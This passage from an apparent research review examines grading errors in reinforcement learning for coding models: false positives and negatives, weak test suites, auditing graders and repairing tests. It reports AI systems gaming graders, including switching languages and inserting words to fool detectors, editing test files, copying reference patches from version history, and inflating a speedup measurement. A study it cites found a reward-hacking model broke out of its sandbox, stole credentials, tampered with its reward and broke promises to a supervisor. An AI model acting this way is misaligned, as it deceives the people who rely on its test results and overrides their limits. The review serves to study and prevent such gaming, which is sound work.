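If a grader rejects one form of correct work and accepts another, the policy can earn reward by switching to the accepted form. Suppose 29% of outputs are correct in a form that the grader always rejects, 1% are correct in a form that it always accepts, and 70% are wrong and always rejected. The FNR is 97% and J is only 0.03. But only the accepted form earns reward, so under the same exponential growth it makes up half of all outputs when T reaches 4.6 and nearly all of them later. Training with this grader therefore produces a policy that is almost always right, whereas training with the grader that had a J of 0.79 produced one that mostly used an exploit.

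Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the grader rejected every correct answer written in English. The false negative rate started near 100% but fell quickly as Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that kept the language-detection program from identifying its answers as English. Both models then got better at arithmetic, but after a longer delay than in the other runs with systematic false negatives.

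False negatives of this kind still do harm, because the policy adopts whatever form the grader accepts, even one that users might not want, such as answers in Chinese. They do more harm when the policy never produces an accepted form, as when hidden tests require a function name that it never uses.

The same combination of two grader errors can affect models differently. A grader that accepted "Certainly" but rejected anything in English only delayed Qwen's training, because Qwen's Chinese answers didn't contain the word. With the same grader, OLMo's training collapsed completely.

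### Why this is compatible with the theory of random errors

Rad and colleagues' result that a positive J leads to a good policy holds only when error rates are constant, but if the rates change, their formula still applies at each moment. The formula predicts the plateau with near misses because, as the FPR approaches 100%, J approaches zero and learning stops.

But changing error rates can't fully explain the collapse with "python". That grader never rejected a correct answer, so its J could not fall below zero, and the formula would predict a stall instead of a decline. The formula assumes the policy chooses between correct and wrong outputs, but a real policy learns approaches that each produce some of both.

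For example, suppose a policy works step by step in 99% of its outputs and gets 20% of those right. The other 1% are Python-style answers that are almost always wrong but always pass. If the policy doesn't improve at working step by step, that approach earns an average reward of 0.2 and the Python style earns 1. With exponential growth, the Python style becomes more common than step-by-step work at T = ln(99)/0.8 = 5.7. The policy's accuracy falls as the Python style spreads, although J is never negative.

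### Wider effects on the model

Rewarding mistakes may also change how a model behaves on other tasks. Most of the evidence comes from models that learned to cheat openly, which is different from writing an honest but incomplete patch that a weak test suite accepts.

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, found that training on overt reward hacking made models more likely to misbehave on prompts unlike those used in training (cited in Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

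Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) later tested this on a larger scale in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, training a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward. But it appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader or a way to gain reward by misbehaving, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research.

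This experiment is strong evidence that large amounts of reward hacking in training can lead to harmful behaviour elsewhere. It doesn't show how much weak tests contributed, because the researchers chose the environments for being hackable, not specifically for having weak tests. They also describe the experiment as a stand-in for training without their usual efforts to prevent and detect hacking, so faults were probably more common than in a normal run.

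Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, measured whether models follow their grader's preferences when these differ from those of users or developers. They fine-tuned two copies of each model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, for example, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. The other set reverses these preferences. If both copies tend to follow the preference that their own documents attribute to the grader, the model is favouring the grader.

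They applied this to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but using the tool would let it finish the job. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

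The o3 results are about reinforcement learning in general and can't be attributed to weak tests or tampering. The researchers didn't vary how accurate the graders were, and working out what a grader rewards can raise a model's score even if the grader makes no mistakes. The trend also comes from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear.

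Højmark and colleagues' other comparison does involve tampering. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks graded by unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the tampering version of gpt-oss-120b shifted its coding style towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them. This may not carry over to weak tests, since a policy can learn to write incomplete patches without any concept of what its grader rewards.

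## Checking graders before training

A developer can find many grading errors before training by running the grader on work known to be correct or wrong. Most of the effort goes into getting suitable work, so the table lists the checks from least to most effort.

| Check | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The untouched repository must fail | Tests that pass without any fix | Wrong patches that pass |
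| The reference patch must pass | Broken tests, missing packages, too little time or memory | Correct patches that fail |
| Other correct solutions must pass | Tests that require unstated details | Wrong patches that pass |
| Deliberately wrong solutions must fail | Weak tests | Correct patches that fail |
| People read a sample of tasks and grades | Unclear instructions, wrong reference answers, mistakes in the other checks | Rare errors |

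### The untouched repository and the reference patch

Every coding task comes with its original repository and a reference patch, so nearly all builders of training sets check that the tests fail on the original code and pass with the patch. Neither check grades a wrong patch. The weak test suite for `unique` would pass both checks, because the old function fails its tests and the maintainer's fix passes them. The pylint tests that require the name `get_annotation` would also pass both. In the training data behind *Arctic-SWE*, a plausible wrong patch received full reward on nearly a third of the tasks that had passed both checks.

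The untouched repository also has to fail the tests for the right reason. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a set of coding tasks in a networked game engine, requires the unfinished project to compile and then fail on the behaviour removed to create the task. A failure caused only by a bad test file or a misconfigured machine doesn't count.

The reference check is worth repeating because a task can break after its release. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, examined Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal. People and language models had reviewed the tasks and looked for exploits before release, but within months 28 tasks needed repair. Of those, 12 had broken at least partly because a package, web page or online service had changed. Rerunning the reference solution catches this kind of failure. Buchanan and colleagues also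 raised tight time limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution needs, because a correct but slightly slower solution might otherwise fail.

### Correct solutions that differ from the reference

To find tests that are too strict, a developer needs correct solutions that take different approaches from the reference solution, and has to confirm without the grader that they are correct. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tightened the grader for KernelBench, whose tasks require writing faster programs for graphics processors, but tested each change only on the reference solution. One change blocked a PyTorch function that legitimate solutions can use to compile their code. The reference solution still passed because it doesn't use that function.

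A larger collection of known solutions helps, but they may all resemble each other. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised grader that accepted all 11 known solutions to a task, then rejected a new correct one because it no longer collected a file that the new solution needed. Even if the 11 had been a random sample of correct solutions, their passing would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a grader that rejects up to 24% of correct solutions.

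### Wrong solutions made from correct ones

The easiest way to get a wrong solution to test a grader with is to damage a correct one. *LegoEnv* (2026) builds tasks in which an agent changes records in a simulated world. Each check that something was written must fail when a particular step of the reference solution is removed. For example, if the task is to cancel an order and notify the customer, the check for the notification should fail when that step is left out. Each check that something was left alone must fail in at least one state of the world. These conditions exclude checks that test nothing, but a check can meet them and still require more than the task does.

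*Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, applies a similar rule to whole graders. A grader must give the starting state a score of 0, a correct final state 1, and every deliberately wrong state less than 1. If it fails, a language model rewrites it and the system tests the new version on newly generated states. After two failed rewrites, the system discards the task.

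Rajan tested graders for scientific tasks by mechanically damaging correct outputs, using changes such as rescaling numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows and replacing values with NaN ("not a number"). Five of 40 graders accepted a clearly wrong output. One grader for tables of optimisation results checked only each table's row count and minimum value, so it gave full reward even when the locations of the optima were all NaN. An AI agent that spent up to an hour looking for shortcuts in each task finished four of these five and scored 0 on all four. Mechanical damage revealed loose tolerances and unread fields that the agent had missed.

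### Asking a model to attack the tests

Damaged solutions cover only the kinds of damage that someone thought of. A language model can search more widely if a developer asks it to pass the tests without solving the task. In Rajan's main audit, Claude Sonnet 4 tried this on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The prompt included the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and described that patch as the fix to avoid. The model proposed up to three patches per task and rated its confidence in each out of 10. Rajan ran the 127 patches rated 7 or higher, and 25 of them passed, covering 14 of the 49 tasks.

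The June 2026 version of the paper counted all 14 tasks as exploitable. But a model looking for a short patch that passes may write the real fix. In the November version, Rajan compared the passing patches with the reference patches, and five were the same apart from trivial differences. For the other 20, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote scripts that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and 18 patches behaved differently from the reference on at least one input. That left 11 exploitable tasks. In one of them, Django should return the contents of a block of memory, but the patch always returns the word "memoryview", which is what the block in the test contains.

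Behaving differently from the reference patch doesn't prove that a patch is wrong either, so the rate depends on the definition:

| What makes a task exploitable | Tasks | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the attacker's patches passes | 14 of 49 | 29% | 18–42% |
| A passing patch differs from the reference on some input | 11 of 49 | 22% | 13–36% |
| A person reading the passing patches calls one a hack | 8 of 49 | 16% | 9–29% |
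| A passing patch differs on an input that the issue describes | 4 of 49 | 8% | 3–19% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples. They account only for random sampling error, but Rajan used the first 50 tasks in the dataset, minus one whose reference patch failed, rather than a random sample. All 49 come from astropy and Django, and the other ten projects in the benchmark could have better or worse tests.

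Rajan also attacked 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a public training set. The results were usable for 16 of them, where the reference patch passed and at least one of the attacker's patches could be applied. An attack passed on four of the 16, but on two of those the attacker's description of its patches matches the real fix, and Rajan had not stored the full files needed to check. The exploitable share is therefore between 2 in 16 (interval 4–36%) and 4 in 16 (10–50%), which is too wide a range to tell whether this training set is better or worse than the benchmark.

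The attacker's success also depends on what it sees. Claude Sonnet 5.5 exploited an average of 57.8% of the 49 tasks when it saw part of the reference patch and 32.0% when it didn't. The lower figure is more relevant to training because a policy doesn't see the reference patch. Without the excerpt to show it what to avoid, the attacker also reproduced the reference patch in 28 of its 91 passing attempts, so an audit that doesn't compare passing attempts with the reference patch would count many correct solutions as exploits.

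The three attack runs with Sonnet 5.5 and the scripts for comparing patches cost $14.36 in model fees, far less than building a single task usually costs. These attacks also find gaps that remain after expensive repairs. Dan and colleagues had already repaired SWE-bench Pro V2, but one attempt with the tests hidden and one with them visible were enough to exploit 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

The way tasks are counted can also change the result. Zhong and colleagues had three models attack 1,968 terminal tasks and counted 323 (16%) as exploitable. Zeng and colleagues, whose paper shares some authors with the first, report the same total of 3,632 successful attacks but count 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%) as exploitable. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, the counts are 13 and 47 out of 89. Both papers count 238 tasks from the SETA set, so the difference probably comes from how they merged overlapping versions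 of the Terminal-Bench tasks.

### Do models score higher on exploitable tasks?

If weak tests inflate scores, models should pass exploitable tasks more often than equally difficult tasks with sound tests. Rajan looked for this pattern in the public results of 134 systems on the same 49 tasks. In the June version, after a correction for difficulty, systems scored 14.1 percentage points higher on the 14 flagged tasks than on the rest, and 123 of the 134 systems did better on the flagged tasks.

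The systems all took the same test, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the flagged group happened to contain a few unusually easy tasks, nearly every system would score higher on it. Adding more systems would make the average gap look more precise, but it would not reduce the effect of chance in which tasks were flagged. An interval that reflects only the variation between systems is therefore much too narrow.

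The November version addresses this by drawing 2,000 random groups of tasks with the same mix of difficulty ratings. The gap was at least 14.1 points in 8% of draws. When Rajan removed the three tasks that only the real fix had passed, the gap fell to 7.6 points, which random groups matched a quarter of the time. So the original result is weak evidence that weak tests inflate scores.

The stronger attacker's 28 exploitable tasks give a gap of 28.6 points, which at most one random group in 2,000 reached. However, this attacker could exploit a task only if it could get some patch through the tests, and such tasks are also easier to pass honestly. It got a patch through on 32 tasks, and flagging all 32 gives almost the same gap, 27.1 points. The human difficulty ratings evidently don't capture everything that makes a task easy to pass. When Rajan matched the random groups on this as well, they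 reached the 28.6-point gap in 9% of draws.

Combining three runs of the attacker gives a clearer signal. The 29 tasks that were exploitable in at least two runs have a gap of 30.9 points, and only 1.4% of matched random groups had a gap that large. Rajan calls the effect real but modest. That seems fair, although nearly all the tasks the attacker could pass were also exploitable, which leaves few for comparison. A higher pass rate also doesn't show that the systems' passing patches were wrong.

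### Fuzzing the grader itself

An answer checker is a small program, so a developer can fuzz it, which means feeding it many generated inputs to find where it misbehaves. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed graders for arithmetic answers, short Python programs and tool calls, which are structured requests that an agent sends to other software. Each grader had a loose version with deliberate bugs and a strict version without them. Ray generated answers with known labels and ran both versions on each. Any answer that only the loose version accepted pointed to a bug.

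The bugs are ordinary programming shortcuts. The loose arithmetic grader accepts the first number in a response, even if the final answer is different. The loose tool-call grader checks that the required fields exist but not what they contain. The loose code grader runs only the visible tests and also accepts a program that merely prints the expected result. Ray then added checks one at a time and measured the share of wrong answers that each grader still accepted:

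| Grader | Loose version | After each added check, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83% | Require a marked final answer: 23%. Reject contradictory answers: 23%. Narrow the numerical tolerance: 0% |
| Tool calls | 87% | Check the tool's name: 75%. Check the values: 37%. Reject extra fields: 25%. Reject duplicate fields: 12%. Reject surrounding text: 0% |
| Code | 55% | Ignore printed text: 26%. Add hidden tests: 0% |

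The drop at each step depends on the order of the steps. The check for contradictions changed nothing, perhaps because the final-answer rule had already removed the cases the check would have caught.

Next, Ray tested how quickly a simple search finds these bugs. From a fixed pool of answer templates, it found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials for arithmetic and 98 of 100 for tool calls. These rates depend heavily on the share of exploits in the pool. If three quarters of the templates are exploits, two random draws include at least one 94% of the time. Another search kept and varied the templates that earned the most reward. Against the loose arithmetic grader, it reached an average reward of 0.967, while only 0.154 of the answers were correct. With the strict grader, both figures were 0.762, but they had to be equal because that grader also served as the measure of correctness.

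Ray deliberately made the loose graders faulty, so their error rates aren't estimates for graders in use, and the searches trained no language model. A replay on existing open-source checkers is more informative. The mathematics checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All 10 mentioned the right value in passing but didn't present it as a final answer, so accepting them was an error only if the task requires that format. A checker built on the SymPy library accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test responses, while math-verify could read 90. The third tool, jsonschema, rejected all 80 bad tool calls because it couldn't read any of them. A zero false-positive rate means little unless the developer also knows how much of the input the grader could read.

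### What people find in a sample

When a model audits tasks, its findings also need checking. Buchanan and colleagues used AI agents to look for defects in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and left the final decisions to its maintainers. Measured against the 28 tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired, the agents had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%, which corresponds to flagging 35 tasks and being right about 20. These figures may overstate the agents' accuracy, because their reports influenced which tasks were repaired.

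The same team tried the method on 34 tasks from a different collection, and people reviewed all 34. The reviewers confirmed 12 of the agents' 14 flags. In tasks that the agents had passed, they also found a wrong reference answer, a grader that gave varying results, and a question with two plausible answers.

Two audits of the DeepSWE benchmark show how much the result depends on the final judgement of whether a patch is wrong. Yao and colleagues judged 43.5% of accepted patches to be wrong, while Rajan judged only 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) to be. The models and patches differed, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. In Rajan's audit, 542 of the patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference on something that the instructions specify. Two AI reviewers agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter AI review kept 12, which Rajan presents as a lower bound. So the two audits may have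 found similar numbers of discrepancies and disagreed mainly about which ones matter. AI models made these judgements in both audits, and people reading a few dozen of the disputed patches could do more to settle the question than another automated run.

### What a clean audit leaves open

The model that attacks a grader in an audit may be weaker than the policy later trained against that grader. Zeng and colleagues had three models attack the same 102 Terminal-Bench tasks without hints or access to the grader's code. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited 37% of the tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol 69% and Claude Opus 5 87%. A developer who relied on Gemini alone would have cleared most of the tasks that Opus could exploit. Running the grader in a separate sandbox lowered the rates to 28%, 31% and 47%, so much of the exploitation was tampering, but the attackers still differed. When the models could read the grader's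 code, each exploited more than 95% of the original tasks.

Repeating a failed attack may not help if the attacker lacks the right idea. One KernelBench grader measures speedup by dividing the reference program's running time by the submission's. Zhong and colleagues found that an attacker with access to the grader's code could tamper with this measurement by slowing the reference program down instead of speeding up its own, and the grader reported a speedup of more than 93,000 times. None of 49 attempts without access to the code used this trick, although it doesn't strictly require that access.

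Even if a grader rejects all of *n* wrong solutions, the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 rejections in a row, the rate could still be 1%, because a grader with that rate would reject all 300 about 5% of the time. At that rate, it would accept about 1,000 of 100,000 wrong rollouts during training. The bound also assumes that the 300 solutions are a random sample of the wrong work that the policy will produce. Solutions from an attacker or a mutation program don't meet this assumption, and old rollouts from the policy itself no longer meet it after some training.

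Small audits are especially likely to miss rare exploits, which training can still make common. If an exploit appears in one rollout in 1,000, a sample of 300 rollouts has a 74% chance of containing no example of it.

### Checking again on fresh rollouts

Auditing a grader with the model's own programs before training can help predict which tasks will produce false-positive reward. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled 16 programs per task from an untrained model and counted those that passed the usual MBPP tests but failed a much larger suite. These counts predicted fairly well which tasks would give the most false-positive reward during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match in order). The audit measures exposure to bad reward rather than harm to the model. It also overcounts, since Zhang could confirm only about 48% of the rewarded "false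 positives" as wrong code.

The prediction worked partly because the small models in that study kept making the same kinds of mistake, and the share of false positives did not grow over 400 training steps. An audit done before training would become outdated if the policy changed more. With Egashira and colleagues' near-miss grader, a false-positive rate measured at the start of training would have been useless within about 50 steps.

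Yao and colleagues give further reason to check new attempts. On 128 tasks from three benchmarks, they compared cheaper methods with their full audit of every accepted patch. Yu and colleagues' method, which generates tests before any attempts are examined, caught 9.9% of the patches that the full audit had rejected. Auditing up to three sampled attempts per task, then running the resulting tests on all the others, caught 72.4%. The comparison favours this sampling method because it shares the full audit's procedure. About half of the patches that either method rejected had passed the full audit, so failing one of these tests is better treated as a reason to inspect the patch than as a final grade.

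A developer can therefore audit a random sample of newly accepted rollouts at regular intervals. If 5% of accepted rollouts are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Yao and colleagues' full audit cost roughly $9 per patch, so a sample of 60 would cost about $540. Rejected rollouts need a separate sample, because a policy that has found a new correct approach may be failing tests that nobody had reason to question before.

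## Repairing weak tests and the effect on the trained model

Repairing weak tests takes time and money, so it is worth doing only if it changes what a model learns. The most direct way to find out is to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the original tests and one with repaired tests, and compare them on other tasks. In June 2026, Rajan called this comparison the natural next step after auditing test suites. Two such experiments followed within months, and one found a clear benefit while the other found almost none.

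### Weak suites in the Arctic-SWE training data

*Arctic-SWE*, led by researchers at the data company Snowflake, gathered 21,099 tasks from three public training sets: R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. The standard checks on the original code and the reference patch passed 17,861 of them. In about half of the rest, the reference patch failed the task's own tests.

For each remaining task, an AI agent running on Qwen3.8-27B then wrote plausible wrong patches, of the kind someone might write from the issue alone, and correct patches that worked differently from the reference. It ran both through the grader used in training. On 5,351 tasks (30%), a wrong patch earned full reward. The true number could be higher, because the agent may have missed weaknesses in other suites, or lower, because the agent itself decided which patches were wrong and nobody checked those decisions independently.

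One of the tasks comes from Pillow, an image library whose function for inverting colours crashed on pure black-and-white images. The only test that decides the reward calls the function but doesn't check what it returns, so a patch that returns the image unchanged passes.

Weak suites were most common in Scale-SWE, at 35.5% of tasks, compared with 21.8% in SWE-rebench. In Scale-SWE, a model wrote each issue from the tests, which ensures that the issue mentions what the tests check but doesn't make the tests better at rejecting wrong patches.

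### How the team strengthened the tests

The same model then revised the weak suites. It could see the reference patch, so it might write tests that only this patch could pass, as happened in SWE-ABS. The team therefore told the model that every new check must follow from the issue or from the project's established public behaviour. The team also ruled out checks on private functions, internal constants and the reference patch's exact wording. Each revised suite had to pass the same two standard checks.

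This produced 4,909 revised suites, 92% of those attempted. For another 281 tasks, the model classified the suite as not weak, so the audit evidently mislabeled some suites.

A typical revision added about four tests, but some revisions only corrected an existing check. One suite contained `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, which passes for any non-empty list. It looks like a check for exactly one item, but Python treats the `1` as an error message. The revised test compares the list with its exact expected contents.

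The procedure didn't require the new suites to reject the wrong patches that had exposed weaknesses in the old ones, which was an important gap. The team added that requirement only after making the suites used in training, and has tried it on just 20 tasks. One of those tasks was to add support for whole folders to doccmd, a tool that runs commands on code examples in documentation. A wrong patch looked only for `.md` and `.rst` files and ignored the user's settings. It earned full reward from the original tests but none from the strengthened ones.

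### Training on the same tasks with both sets of tests

After removing 20 tasks with unusable revisions, the team trained Qwen3.5-4B twice on the remaining 4,889 tasks, changing only the tests between runs. It evaluated the models on 483 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with four attempts at each. Before training, the model solved 47.4%.

| | Original tests | Strengthened tests |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | at most 55.5% through step 350 | 59.1% at step 200 |
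| Training tasks mastered by step 250 | 40.9% | 29.0% |

The model trained with strengthened tests was ahead at every step the team compared, although it appeared to be doing worse on its own training tasks. It appeared worse because the system counts a task as mastered the first time all eight rollouts in a group pass, and then never uses that task again.

Suppose that four of eight rollouts fix the `unique` function properly and the other four use `sorted(set(items))`. All eight pass the original weak suite, so the group provides no training signal, and the system retires the task before the policy has learned the difference. If the suite also tests the order of the items, only the four proper fixes pass. The update favours them, and the task stays in use.

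This can happen even when the suite rejects some wrong patches. If the policy is right half the time and the suite accepts all correct patches and 80% of wrong ones, each rollout has a 90% chance of passing. All eight rollouts then pass 43% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a suite that makes no mistakes.

The lower figure for mastery therefore partly reflects stricter grading. The 12-point gap may not consist entirely of false successes, because the two policies learned different things and some of the new tests may reject correct patches. The retirement rule may also account for part of the benefit. By step 250, the run with the original tests had retired about 2,000 tasks and the run with the new tests about 1,400, which left the second model more tasks to practise on. Repeating the experiment without retirement would show how much this mattered.

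In another comparison, the team trained one model on 7,500 tasks that had passed the agent's audit and another on 7,500 tasks that had mostly failed it. The model trained on the passing tasks was better at all five steps compared, and this time it had also mastered more of its tasks (35.3% against 23.8%). Many of the rejected tasks had overly strict tests or incomplete issues, so a policy may never pass them reliably. Strengthening weak tests thus lowers the share of mastered tasks, while removing unfair tasks raises it, so this share is a poor guide to whether the grading has improved.

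### Limits of the Arctic-SWE result

Most of the team's comparisons use a single run per setting, so chance could explain some of the difference. In its other experiments, average differences below about two points were within the normal variation between runs. The gap here was at least 3.6 points at every step compared, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. But these measurements all come from the same two runs, so they are not independent evidence.

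All the models also used the same agent software, and the team used SWE-bench Verified both to evaluate models and to choose which checkpoints to report. Choosing checkpoints this way is a bigger concern for the team's best scores than for a comparison at matched steps. The final 4B model, trained on the 7,500 audited tasks, scored 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on unaudited R2E-Gym tasks scored 62.0%. Both scored 38.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which the team kept for final testing. These two runs also differed in other settings. For the pair trained with original and strengthened tests, the team reports results only on SWE-bench Verified, so the benefit may not carry over to other benchmarks.

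The final 4B model was also trained without the tasks that had strengthened tests, because the team did not have time to prepare them, so it does not show what those tests can add to a full-scale run. A 9B model whose training included these tasks scored 65.7%, compared with 63.8% for one trained without them, but the two runs also differed in two other settings.

Better tests also can't stop an agent from copying the answer, because a copy of the reference patch passes any sound test suite. In one run, the project's version history still contained that patch, and the share of rollouts that looked ahead in the history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. The remedy is to delete the later history before training, as the team did in its main experiments.

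### Better tests for programming contests

Tests for contest problems are easier to repair than tests for repository tasks because many contest problems have several known correct solutions. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used these solutions to build tests for 26,600 problems. In one example, a program must compute the total distance from every point in a tree-shaped network to its root. A slow program that walks every path separately may finish in time on random trees, which are usually shallow, but it runs out of time on a very large tree that forms a single long chain.

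GPT-4o can write small inputs directly but is unreliable at writing very large ones, so it also writes programs that generate inputs. Some produce random inputs within the allowed limits, or inputs for each possible kind of answer, such as "yes" and "no". Others produce inputs designed to break particular wrong or slow solutions. Another program discards inputs that violate the problem's rules. Up to eight human-written solutions then compute the expected outputs, and the system accepts the results if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. This costs about $0.23 per problem.

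The researchers compared their tests with those in TACO, an earlier dataset, and reported that precision on AI-written programs was 11.22 percentage points higher on average. For programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, precision rose from 61.0% to 79.2%, and on the hardest problems it rose from 17.8% to 55.9%. On human-written programs, their tests were slightly less precise than TACO's, at 79.1% against 81.5%.

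They then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with each set of tests, and evaluated it on 105 other problems.

| Tests used for the reward | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| TACO | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| HARDTESTGEN | 39.4% | 64.8% |

With 105 problems, one problem is about one percentage point, so the improvement on first attempts over the untrained model amounts to a single problem. The improvement within ten attempts is more convincing. But the new tests also accepted more of the correct programs (92%, up from 79%, for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B), so the result can't show how much of the benefit came from fewer false positives.

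In *EvolveCoder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 64 solutions to each contest-style problem from eight models and ran them on the existing tests. They gave a language model some of the solutions and their results, and it wrote tests to cover cases the suite had missed or to separate solutions with similar results. Over three rounds, the average number of tests per problem rose from 11 to 35, and the share of solutions that passed fell from 43.8% to 31.2%.

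The researchers trained Qwen3-4B separately on the data from each round. Its average score across several coding benchmarks was 44.8 before training, 46.6 with the initial tests and 49.0 with the tests from the third round. Scores rose with every round, which is some evidence that the tests made a difference. But the number of problems also grew by 15%, from 18,803 to 21,642, because more problems met the filtering rules. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra problems.

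Wrong tests would also lower the pass rate, so its fall doesn't show that the tests became more accurate. Ruan and colleagues discarded any test that fewer than 10% of the solutions passed, reasoning that it was probably faulty. But this rule can remove a valid test of a difficult case and keep a faulty one that enough solutions happen to pass.

### A comparison that found almost no benefit

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP problems, using the roughly three original tests per problem in five runs and about 105 generated tests per problem in another five. Each run lasted 400 steps, and Zhang fixed the main analysis before seeing any data. The larger suites raised the final score on held-out problems by 0.20 percentage points, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the gain. The original tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but this did almost no measurable harm.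 Experiments with two other small models also ruled out a benefit of more than 1.5 points from the larger suites.

This comparison is better controlled than the Arctic-SWE one, but the conditions were very different. Every task in the Arctic-SWE pair had a test suite rated weak in the audit, whereas only some of Zhang's problems did, and Zhang could not confirm many of the apparent false positives as wrong code. Zhang's models were also smaller and wrote short functions, while the Arctic-SWE model edited whole repositories over many steps, and its training dropped each task once the model had passed it eight times. Any of these differences could explain why repair helped in one case and not in the other, and neither experiment isolates their effects.

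### Reweighting the tests a task already has

A developer can also get more information from existing tests without writing new ones. In CodeLift, Xu and colleagues give the most weight to tests that the policy's current patches tend to fail. Suppose that four patches attempt a task with ten tests:

- All four pass seven regression tests.
- Two pass tests 8 and 9, which check the main fix, and the other two fail both.
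- All four fail test 10, which checks an unusual case.

If the reward requires every test to pass, all four patches get 0 and the policy learns nothing. CodeLift groups tests that have identical results, and does the same with patches, which here leaves two kinds of patch. It weights each group of tests by how many kinds of patch fail it, then scales the weights to add up to 1. Neither kind fails the regression tests, so these get no weight. One kind fails tests 8 and 9, and both fail test 10, so tests 8 and 9 together get a weight of 1/3 and test 10 gets 2/3. The better patches pass tests 8 and 9, so they get a reward of 1/3, and the others get 0. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed would give the two kinds 0.9 and 0.7, mostly for not breaking code that already worked.

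CodeLift also tests the repository as it stood each time the agent ran its own tests, so an agent that made a useful change and later spoiled it can get credit for the earlier step. This adds an average of 2.35 versions to test per rollout.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on R2E-Gym with each method:

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, Python tasks |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 26.0% | 12.2% |
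| All tests must pass | 34.6% | 16.5% |
| Reweighted tests | 35.8% | 19.9% |
| Reweighted tests and credit for earlier steps | 38.3% | 20.2% |

Reweighting accounts for most of the gain on SWE-Bench Pro, while credit for earlier steps accounts for most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified. All methods used the same training seed, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

CodeLift does not repair a weak suite. The `sorted(set(items))` patch passes every test in the original `unique` suite, so no choice of weights could lower its reward. Reweighting could also make an unfair test more influential, because few patches pass a test that requires an unstated detail. The method is therefore most useful when the tests are sound but the policy rarely passes all of them.

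### When the repair is faulty

Rajan tried to repair 11 tasks from the SWE-bench Verified audit by having a language model write tests that would reject the wrong patches. A language-model judge read each new test and predicted that the repair would work for 10 of the 11 tasks.

Rajan then ran eight of the tests that the judge had approved. Six failed on the reference patch, one could not run, and one worked. One faulty test expected Django's `escape` function, which converts special characters into HTML codes, to do the reverse. In training, such a test would reject every correct patch.

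Rajan changed the procedure to run each new test on the reference patch before consulting the judge. Of 105 tests with a clear result, Rajan discarded the 65 (62%) that failed. With the remaining tests, only 3 of the 11 tasks would have counted as repaired. Letting the model try again raised this to 9. Simply asking for more tests worked as well as asking for different kinds.

Even the figure of 9 depends on the judge, because the system ran each test on the reference patch but not on the wrong patch the test was supposed to reject. Running each test on both patches would take little extra computation and leave much less for the judge to decide. Some of the attacker's patches in this audit turned out to be the real fix, and no sound test can reject those.

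Newer models write fewer broken tests, but still write some. In *ExecCritic* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol wrote a usable test, meaning one that failed on the original code and passed with the reference patch, for about 88% of SWE-bench Verified issues.

### Repair the tests, rewrite the issue or drop the task

The right remedy depends on which part of the task is wrong. The Arctic-SWE team used all three:

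| Remedy | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the tests | The tests accept wrong patches, but the reference patch is sound | New tests reject correct patches |
| Rewrite the issue | The tests check reasonable behaviour that the issue leaves out | The new text gives away the solution |
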